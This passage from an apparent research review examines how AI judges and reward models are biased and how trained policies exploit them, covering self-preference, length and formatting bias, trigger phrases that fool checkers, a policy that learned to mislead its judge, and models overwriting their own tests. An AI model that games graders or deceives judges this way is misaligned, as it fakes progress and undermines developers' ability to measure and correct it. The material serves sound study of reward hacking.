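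The leakage score for two judges is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If a student's average win rate was 50%, this would mean about 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other judge. Both judges evaluated the same students, so a difference in quality can't explain the gap.

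The score was 16.4% when the judges were Llama and Gemini but about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero score doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair, because the score depends on disagreement between the judges and would miss any bias the two share.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was a more distant relative of the model that wrote the training data:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
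|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the family (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

The bias also increased with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was 23.6% for students trained on the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% for students trained with DPO on the teacher's preferences between answers. A developer who uses the same model to generate training data and measure progress will probably overestimate that progress.

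The judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognize their students' answers. Yet a small classifier matched 82.4% of the answers to the correct student out of three, so the students had recognizable habits. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can evidently favor a familiar style without recognizing whose it is, which fits the familiarity explanation better than the recognition one.

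### Length, formatting, position, tone and authority

Many measured biases are unrelated to who wrote the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 of them. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For biases of style, a model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained some feature, such as an invented citation, and the better one lost it. For position, they put the worse answer first. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

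The results for six of their 18 judges show how widely these biases vary:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | Emotional tone | Authority | All tested biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 22.3% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
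| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 51.4% | 62.5% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | n/a | 4.7% | 3.6% | 11.4% |

Skywork is a reward model that scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. Prometheus, a language model trained specifically to judge, did worse than any of the general-purpose models. Invented citations and emotional language rarely misled the better judges, but length and formatting still did. Accuracy on unmodified answers was a poor predictor of accuracy after the rewriting. Two reward models that did well on the unmodified answers lost about a quarter of their correct verdicts once the answers were rewritten.

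We can't use these percentages as the preference in the training formulas. The rewriting changes both answers in opposite directions, so they differ more than two ordinary answers usually would. Whether a verdict flips also depends on how close the answers were to begin with. And a judge that varies from one reading to the next would flip some verdicts even without the rewriting, and the benchmark doesn't subtract those flips.

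The results for race and gender also need careful interpretation. When Zhou and colleagues added a sentence about the writer's race to the start of the better answer, one reward model reversed 55% of its correct verdicts. The added sentence was irrelevant to the question, and a judge might reasonably mark an answer down for that. A control with an equally irrelevant sentence about something else would show how much of the effect comes from race. Zhou and colleagues also found that reward models were generally more sensitive to these sentences than prompted language models.

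### Searching for unknown biases

A benchmark tests only the biases that its designers thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate the search for others. A language model reads sample answers with their rewards and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible, and the average difference in reward shows how much the reward model favors it. The search keeps the features that the reward model favors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavors, generates variations on them, and repeats.

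They applied this to the Skywork reward model in the table above, one of the two least biased reward models on JudgeBiasBench. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts. One of the odder findings was that, on questions about politics, Skywork often gave a higher reward to answers with triple spaces between words. This finding came about by accident, after one of the sample answers contained a typo. Skywork penalized typos and repeated words, but adding extra spaces raised the reward.

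In the last round of the search, triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase corresponds to a 60% preference for the triple-spaced version of an answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred that version 3% of the time. Few models use triple spacing, so training would have little of it to amplify.

A preference for invented detail is more worrying, because language models produce it readily. On questions about events that never happened, answers with specific false details scored 2.52 higher than those without them, which corresponds to a preference of about 93%. The 53% preference in the earlier examples corresponds to a gap of only 0.12.

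Some biases also depend on the topic. Skywork favored bold text across a broad mix of prompts but favored lists only in a narrower set of how-to questions. An audit that averages over all prompts could miss a strong preference for lists on the prompts where lists are most common.

Wang and colleagues' search counts a reward model's preference as a bias only if it conflicts with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments, so it can't detect a bias that the two models share.

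### Errors that judges share

Shared errors appear to be common. In Kohli's study, described earlier, a panel of nine judges from seven developers gave about as much information as two independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had made their mistakes independently. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

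When all nine AI judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when unanimous. The models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators, whose mistakes overlapped much less.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. This is closer to grading a chatbot's answers than labeling pairs of sentences is, and the panel was still equivalent to only about 2.0 independent votes. Nobody has fully explained the overlap, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways, so they may well pick up the same misleading cues. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

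### When judges can barely tell good from bad

Some tasks are hard enough that a judge's verdicts contain little information about quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, luck typically moves a score by about 5 percentage points.

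A small bias easily sways a judge like this. If we treat every pair as having the same difference in quality, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the model's 60% accuracy into a quality gap of about 0.41 and the human's 77% into a gap of about 1.21. A bonus of 0.12 for some irrelevant feature would then be 30% as large as the model's gap, but only 10% as large as the human's. Developers who want AI systems to choose which research to pursue would be relying on judges roughly this easy to sway.

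### Choosing among people's texts

Companies also use language models to choose among texts that people submit, where a bias affects those people directly. *AI-AI Bias* (*PNAS*, 2025) borrowed its design from studies of employment discrimination. Language models chose between consumer products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by either a person or a language model. The models consistently favored items with AI-written descriptions. Human raters favored these items less, which suggests that better writing explains only part of the models' preference.

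*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar preference in résumé screening. Models favored résumés they had written over human-written ones, even with controls for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

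So an applicant could gain a lot by finding out which model an employer uses and rewriting their résumé with that model. In Coate and Loury's model of hiring, workers respond to employers' standards by deciding whether to learn a skill, but rewriting a résumé takes minutes and leaves the applicant's skills unchanged. If every applicant did it, the advantage would disappear, and employers might learn less from résumés. The experiments measured only the models' choices, so they don't show whether real applicants notice the preference and adapt to it.

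### What a fixed test set can't show

A policy in training adapts by producing more of whatever earns a reward, so a judge may perform differently during training than it did on a fixed set of answers.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that a policy can learn to trigger from errors that it can't. Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 2% of the bad answers in a test set. One does so at random, while the other accepts every bad answer that starts with a certain phrase, as 2% of them do. The judges have the same error rate on the test set, but a policy can learn to start every answer with the phrase, and the second judge would then accept all of its bad answers.

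Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols and stock phrases that usually introduce a chain of reasoning led AI judges to accept wrong responses. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. A test set of ordinary answers might contain no such responses and so fail to reveal this weakness.

A judge's error rate also depends on how hard the questions are. One judge without an answer key rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. As a policy masters the easy problems, more of what it still has to learn is in the hard ones, where this judge is least reliable, so an error rate measured at the start of training can soon be out of date. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often a policy comes across errors it can exploit, but they found no study that measured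 this directly during reinforcement learning.

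## Training experiments: what a biased judge does to the model it scores

Researchers can test how a judge's bias affects a policy by adding a known bias to the judge and training the policy on the judge's scores. They can keep a second score without the bias to check whether the answers are really improving.

### Planting a bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One judge scores each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. Training then uses

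reward = clean score + α × (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not)

Only the total affects training, but the researchers record both parts, so they can tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

The experiments used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Both judges were copies of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. Each feature had a separate run on each of two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs.

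In six of the eight, the total reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang and colleagues define its start as the first step where both the average bonus and the feature's share of high-scoring answers pass set thresholds.

| Task | Favored feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio with success | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
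| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The benchmarks are IFBench for the instruction runs and HealthBench for the health runs. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 33.3. Training with any of the three biased judges produced a model that scored lower than the untrained one. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The bonuses for words and warm closings eliminated most of that gain, and the bonus for self-praise lowered the score below that of the untrained model.

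Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by another AI judge. In the instruction runs, the model that had learned to praise its own answers scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the biased judge's preferences. A developer who checked only this benchmark might have picked the self-praising model.

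These bonuses are far larger than the slight preferences that tests of judges often find. A bonus of 0.5 equals half the range of the clean score, so an average answer with the right closing phrase can outscore a very good one without it.

### How soon and how fast a shortcut spreads

The odds ratios in the table come from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, the policy first exploited the features most closely associated with success. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score was already making these features more common, so there were more answers containing them for the bonus to reinforce.

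This is only a rough pattern, since each task had three runs. The ratios are also noisy. For the three-part format, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The analysis doesn't control for how common each feature was at the start, which could explain much of the difference in timing.

Self-praise increased the reward from the beginning, even though it was negatively associated with success. If half of all other answers succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the self-praising ones do. If the clean score were simply pass or fail, self-praising answers would score 0.15 lower on average but receive a bonus of 0.5. The policy still took more than 450 steps to make much use of self-praise.

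Two runs never diverged: the one with warm closings in the instruction task and the one with the three-part format in the health task. Wang and colleagues think this is because each feature was rare in its task, and that the policy might have found them with longer training.

A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but not in proportion. As α went from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0, the onset for favored words in the health task moved from step 133 to 91 to 70. For the three-part format, it moved from 316 to 301 to 262. The format's spread after onset hardly depended on the bonus, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at all three values of α.

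Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the format's difficulty. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. GRPO's normalization may help explain why the size of the bonus mattered so little, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of a bonus among answers that otherwise tie. If so, much smaller bonuses could have similar effects late in training, when most answers score alike. These experiments don't test this, because the smallest bonus they used was 0.3.

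### Finding the onset in training logs

Developers who train with an ordinary judge have no clean score to compare its scores with. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs, using only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature has spread, and counts how often it appears at training steps in between to narrow down when the increase began.

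The best version detected hacking in all six runs and cost about five cents per run. Its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the three-part format, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define. Two simpler monitors, which looked at sampled answers one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A single self-praising answer may look harmless until someone compares it with what the model wrote 400 steps earlier.

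The agent's estimate of when hacking began also depends on how it searches. In a development run with a different model, it compared little more than the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631, although the favored words had begun to spread around step 116. The main test covered only the six runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### A few hundred biased comparisons

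A reward model usually picks up its preferences from the comparisons it trains on, not from a bonus that developers add on purpose. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few comparisons this takes. They started with a public set of AI-labeled comparisons and deleted every pair where either response contained bold text or a list. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same response without it.

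To test the resulting reward models, they used 200 pairs of responses that differed only in the formatting.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest dose, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. These percentages show how often the formatted version got the higher reward, not by how much, so we can't use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert them into reward gaps.

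The deletions made the reward models unusually easy to bias. Once no other pair contained a list, the added pairs were the only evidence about lists, and they all pointed the same way. In ordinary data, lists appear in both preferred and rejected responses, which would dilute the effect of a few hundred biased pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to train policies. One reward model was trained without added pairs, and the others with somewhat larger shares of them, such as 1.4% of pairs favoring lists. They had Llama 3 8B write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, paired the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one, and trained on these pairs with DPO. All four policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model.

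This includes the policy trained with the reward model that had no added pairs, even though that model scored lists higher only 51% of the time. Lists may have spread there because they were more common in responses that the reward model scored highly for other reasons, as in the earlier example of careful and careless answers. But 200 test pairs are too few to rule out a slight preference for lists, which could also explain the spread.

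Training in rounds made the effect stronger. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a version of the model that used much less formatting and split 60,000 prompts into three rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses, the same biased reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on those rankings. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as one trained on all 60,000 at once, and it used more after the later rounds.

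The reward model stayed fixed throughout, but each round used the latest policy as its new reference model, so the KL penalty limited only the change within a round. PPO, a policy-gradient method that also scores new responses as it trains, likewise produced more formatting than a single pass of DPO.

### Random errors and learnable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of checker error on a task where a program can compute the right answer. The researchers used a variant of GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on decimal addition and subtraction problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one type of error at a time in the checker. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems right.

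| Error in the checker | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

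A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little damage to Qwen, because no way of answering made a mistake more likely to pass. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Few answers contained the word at first, so this checker made very few mistakes and its discrimination index, J, was close to 1. But the model could learn to produce the word, and once every answer contained it, the checker accepted everything and J was zero.

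Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Reversing 50% stopped learning, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts, because J is then zero. The tolerance depends on the model, though. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the same study reversed only 30%. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

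Errors that reject good answers were also fairly harmless in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, even when they were systematic. When the checker rejected right answers in a common math format, Qwen stopped using the format and reached 85.2%. In an extreme test where the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. However, if a checker rejects every answer on some subject, the policy can't work around it and learns nothing about that subject.

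A checker's average error rate was a poor guide to how much damage it did. Training plateaued with a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. When Egashira and colleagues changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. They suggest that the one-sided error systematically pushed the models toward guessing too high or too low.

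### What came with the word

The policies learned the whole way of answering that went with the rewarded word, not just the word itself. An answer that begins with "Certainly" usually goes on to solve the problem step by step, so a model that always opens this way still gets many sums right.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of answers containing the trigger when a perfect checker does the scoring. A positive value means that these answers are right more often than others. They calculated it for three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of OLMo's answers, and then trained 51 policies, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. They describe four of the runs in detail:

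| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Share × advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

When the faulty checker rewarded phrases from good solutions, those phrases spread until every answer earned the full reward, and accuracy stopped improving too early. When it rewarded "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. The phrase "let me verify" was about equally unhelpful but half as common. It disappeared as the policy learned to do the sums, and the faulty checker did no harm in this case.

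Gupta and Joshi summarize these experiments as a rule that accuracy falls in line with the product of the two factors. Egashira and colleagues don't claim this, and the four runs don't fit the rule. Accuracy is highest in the run with a product of −0.008 and almost zero in the run with a product of −0.017. The two runs with positive products have accuracies in between.

The checker also has to reward a trigger reliably for a model to exploit it. When the checker accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python", neither model exploited the error, and training went almost normally. When it accepted 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen run at first declined, then partly recovered after about 100 steps. A likely reason the 50% trigger did little harm is that a right answer always earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer with "python" earned 0.5 on average, so solving the problem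 was the better strategy once the model could do it. Gupta and Joshi instead credit a low conditional advantage, but that depends only on which answers are truly right, so it can't change with how often the checker accepts the trigger.

Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one every 10th step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required a perfect checker every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct solutions. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so only the perfect checker provided a training signal.

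### How well the covariance formula fits

The product in the table, a phrase's share multiplied by its conditional advantage, is exactly the covariance between the phrase and true success, because advantages average zero across all answers. Under the covariance formula, a feature becomes more common if it occurs in highly rewarded answers, so the product shows whether the phrase would become more or less common, at least at first, if the checker made no errors. The faulty checker gives the full reward to every answer containing one of the four phrases, so all four have a positive covariance with the reward used in training.

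All four should therefore have become more common, and three did. The exact solution with a KL penalty also limits how common they can become, because even the strongest selection keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions to one another. About 16% of OLMo's answers were right at the start, so "let me verify" should have risen from 6% to at most about 28% of answers, and "reason step by" from 13% to a little under half. In the experiments, the first phrase disappeared and the second ended up in every answer.

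Both results look like the winner-take-all process in Rad and colleagues' theory, in which training without a KL penalty strengthens whichever rewarded behavior is ahead. "Reason step by" was slightly less common than right answers at first, but repeating the prompt works for every problem and is presumably much easier to learn than arithmetic.

The formula is better at predicting when features spread in CHERRL. Features that already correlate with success have a higher covariance with the total reward, and they did spread sooner. The formula also explains why a rare feature spreads slowly at first. But using it to forecast the final models would have overestimated the harm from some errors and badly underestimated the harm from others.

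### Ordinary judges

Judges without a planted bias can also make a policy worse. The usual design for studying this comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used one model as the "gold standard" in place of human preferences, trained other reward models to imitate it, and trained policies to score well with the imitations. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the policies' scores from the imitations kept rising, while their scores from the gold standard eventually began to fall.

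Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used the same design to test whether judges do better if they reason before scoring. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores, from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others first wrote out their reasoning. They then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

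| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard on a test set | Policies' final scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

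Agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, was almost useless for predicting what would happen in training. Two judges that scored 85.9 and 86.0 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

The high scores in the last two rows are misleading. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It had learned instead to write text that misled the judge about what the user had asked for and how good the response was, and it did this in every answer they read. Adding a warning about the trick to the gold standard's instructions didn't help.

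The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8%.

The judges that led to this result had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning. They may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, so that whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. If so, checking a policy with a stronger judge gives little protection when the training judge learned from it. Judges from different companies also make some of the same errors, as Kohli's panel showed. GPT-4.1 had no direct role in training any of these models.

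A similar gap between testing and training appears in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checkers with language models used as checkers. The rule-based checkers often rejected right answers in an unexpected format, which held training back more as the policy got stronger. The language models were considerably more accurate on a fixed test set. But they were also easier to exploit during training, and the policies trained with them ended up worse, according to a summary by Egashira and colleagues.

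Chance can determine whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's weakness, so a developer who trains only once may miss the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that repeated the same training on math problems with ten different random seeds. In five of the runs the policy collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and it settled on them within about 170 steps. With another judge, 94% of a policy's answers became a single stock phrase that normally introduces a chain of reasoning.

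A more accurate judge can't repair a bad rubric. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained with a weak judge got credit for meeting more of the rubric's criteria, but the undeserved share of that new credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without using the rubric, they preferred the model from before training on 78% of prompts, so the policy had got worse at what the criteria were supposed to measure even as it satisfied more of them.

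### Errors that stayed small or helped

Many errors never grow. For example, the leaky test suites described earlier raised the training reward by about 8 points by accepting buggy code, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. The policy apparently found no general way to write buggy programs that would pass the tests.

Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded answers of a certain length. Most of their models never learned to hit the target length reliably, so the checker accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout, and the only effect was slower training. The "python" error had no effect on a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions, because it never wrote the word. This supports the prediction that a bias toward a behavior has little effect if the starting model almost never shows it.

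Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which models could cheat by overwriting their own tests. Only two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of these six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The two models that had learned to cheat without examples only leveled off in real performance. These numbers are too small to show that the examples made cheating more likely, but the examples may have made it more damaging.

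Ordinary judges can also be good enough. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the policy, while judges at 81% or less left it worse than before training. The threshold seems to lie between those two figures, at least for that task. The weaker judges' mistakes also don't seem to have been random. A judge that is right 81% of the time about both good and bad answers has a J of 0.62, and random mistakes at that rate should only slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B learned almost as much as it did from correct rewards even when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, which lowers J to 0.2.

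Some errors may even help. Shang and colleagues show in theory that a wrong reward can keep a policy from getting stuck on mediocre answers. Suppose an excellent answer deserves 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8, and the policy nearly always gives mediocre answers. With correct scores, an excellent answer is only 0.2 points above the average. If the judge wrongly gives mediocre answers 0, an excellent answer is 1 point above the average, so a simple policy gradient pushes five times as hard toward excellent answers. This works only if the policy sometimes produces an excellent answer. GRPO would remove the benefit, because dividing by the standard deviation gives one excellent answer among seven mediocre ones the same advantage under either judge.

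A better test score after training doesn't prove that the judge's errors were harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the starting model, and the question is still open.

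This is a problem for the whole field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. The policies were also small, rarely above 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with OLMo3-32B and again found that random errors caused delays, "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" caused a collapse. A larger model can produce more kinds of answer, which gives it more ways to find a judge's weak spots, but it also solves more problems correctly and so has less to gain from a shortcut.

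## Experiments in which a model grades itself

When a model grades itself, training changes the judge along with the policy. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains on the results. The trained model then writes and scores the answers for the next round. Training depends on which of its own answers the model prefers, for example longer ones or those with a particular mistake.

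### Two early loops and the growth of length

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, this model wrote four answers and graded each one out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on about 4,000 such pairs with DPO. The new model then wrote and graded the answers for a second round of training, which used about 7,000 pairs.

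| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-grading | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and GPT-4, which decided the wins, may have preferred longer ones. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they also preferred the later models. The gain therefore probably didn't come only from length, though length can sway people too. The last column is based on answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model graded its own longer answers.

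*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addressed the length problem. The researchers ranked 16 answers to each prompt by the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model's own probabilities, rather than by grades the model wrote out. In the first round, the top-ranked answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom-ranked one, although the lengths were almost balanced in the preference data from the model's original DPO training.

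They corrected this by subtracting a small penalty for each character, choosing the penalty that brought the average difference closest to zero. A penalty of 0.023 reduced the difference from 1,031 characters to −21. When Zephyr 7B was trained for one round on its own rankings alone, this penalty cut its average answer from 2,570 characters to 2,109 and raised its win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% on a version of the benchmark that adjusts for length. Doubling the penalty overcorrected, cutting answers to 876 characters and lowering the win rate to 14.4%.

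The best version also drew half of its training pairs from the original preference data, and rose from 12.7% to 20.7% after two rounds. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond three rounds. Their penalty, which resembles one that Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy but didn't test, works only for a bias that developers already know about and can measure. Length is one of the easiest biases to measure.

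### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

Self-grading can go wrong without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models revise their own output over ten rounds without changing the models' weights. In each round, the model listed the errors in its latest version, revised it, and kept the revision only if the score it gave went up.

The main task was translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, with quality scored from −25 to 0 (perfect). Compared with a human rater's scores for 50 Yoruba translations, GPT-4 overrated its first versions by 8.1 points on average and its final versions by 14.6. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The human scores did not measurably improve, although the text became more fluent by an automatic measure.

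In one example, the original sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 changed them to rats that had developed diabetes, and kept that error through two revisions. The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0.

An unbiased judge would produce some of this growth too. If scores contain random error and the model keeps a revision only when the score rises, it will tend to keep revisions whose scores are too high by chance. The same thing happens when a model picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by 8.8 points when it wrote only one and by 20.9 points when it chose from 32. With 32 equally good candidates, random error alone would put the winner's score about two standard deviations too high.

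Another test suggests that models do prefer their own style. Xu and colleagues had each model paraphrase translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing lowered the measured quality, but the models' scores rose relative to it. Feedback from a scoring model with access to a correct translation kept the bias low, and the translations improved from round to round.

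### A wrong answer with 60% of the vote

In many recent loops, the model answers the same question many times instead of writing grades. Training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every sample that agrees with it. If 60% of the samples agree on a wrong answer, 30% give the right answer and 10% give a different wrong one, training rewards only the 60%.

The vote gives a reward of 1 to the 60% of samples that share the same wrong answer and 0 to the 30% that are right, so the reward is incorrect for 90% of the samples. The vote accepts none of the right answers and 60 of every 70 wrong ones, so the discrimination index, J, is −0.86, and the policy learns to give that wrong answer more often.

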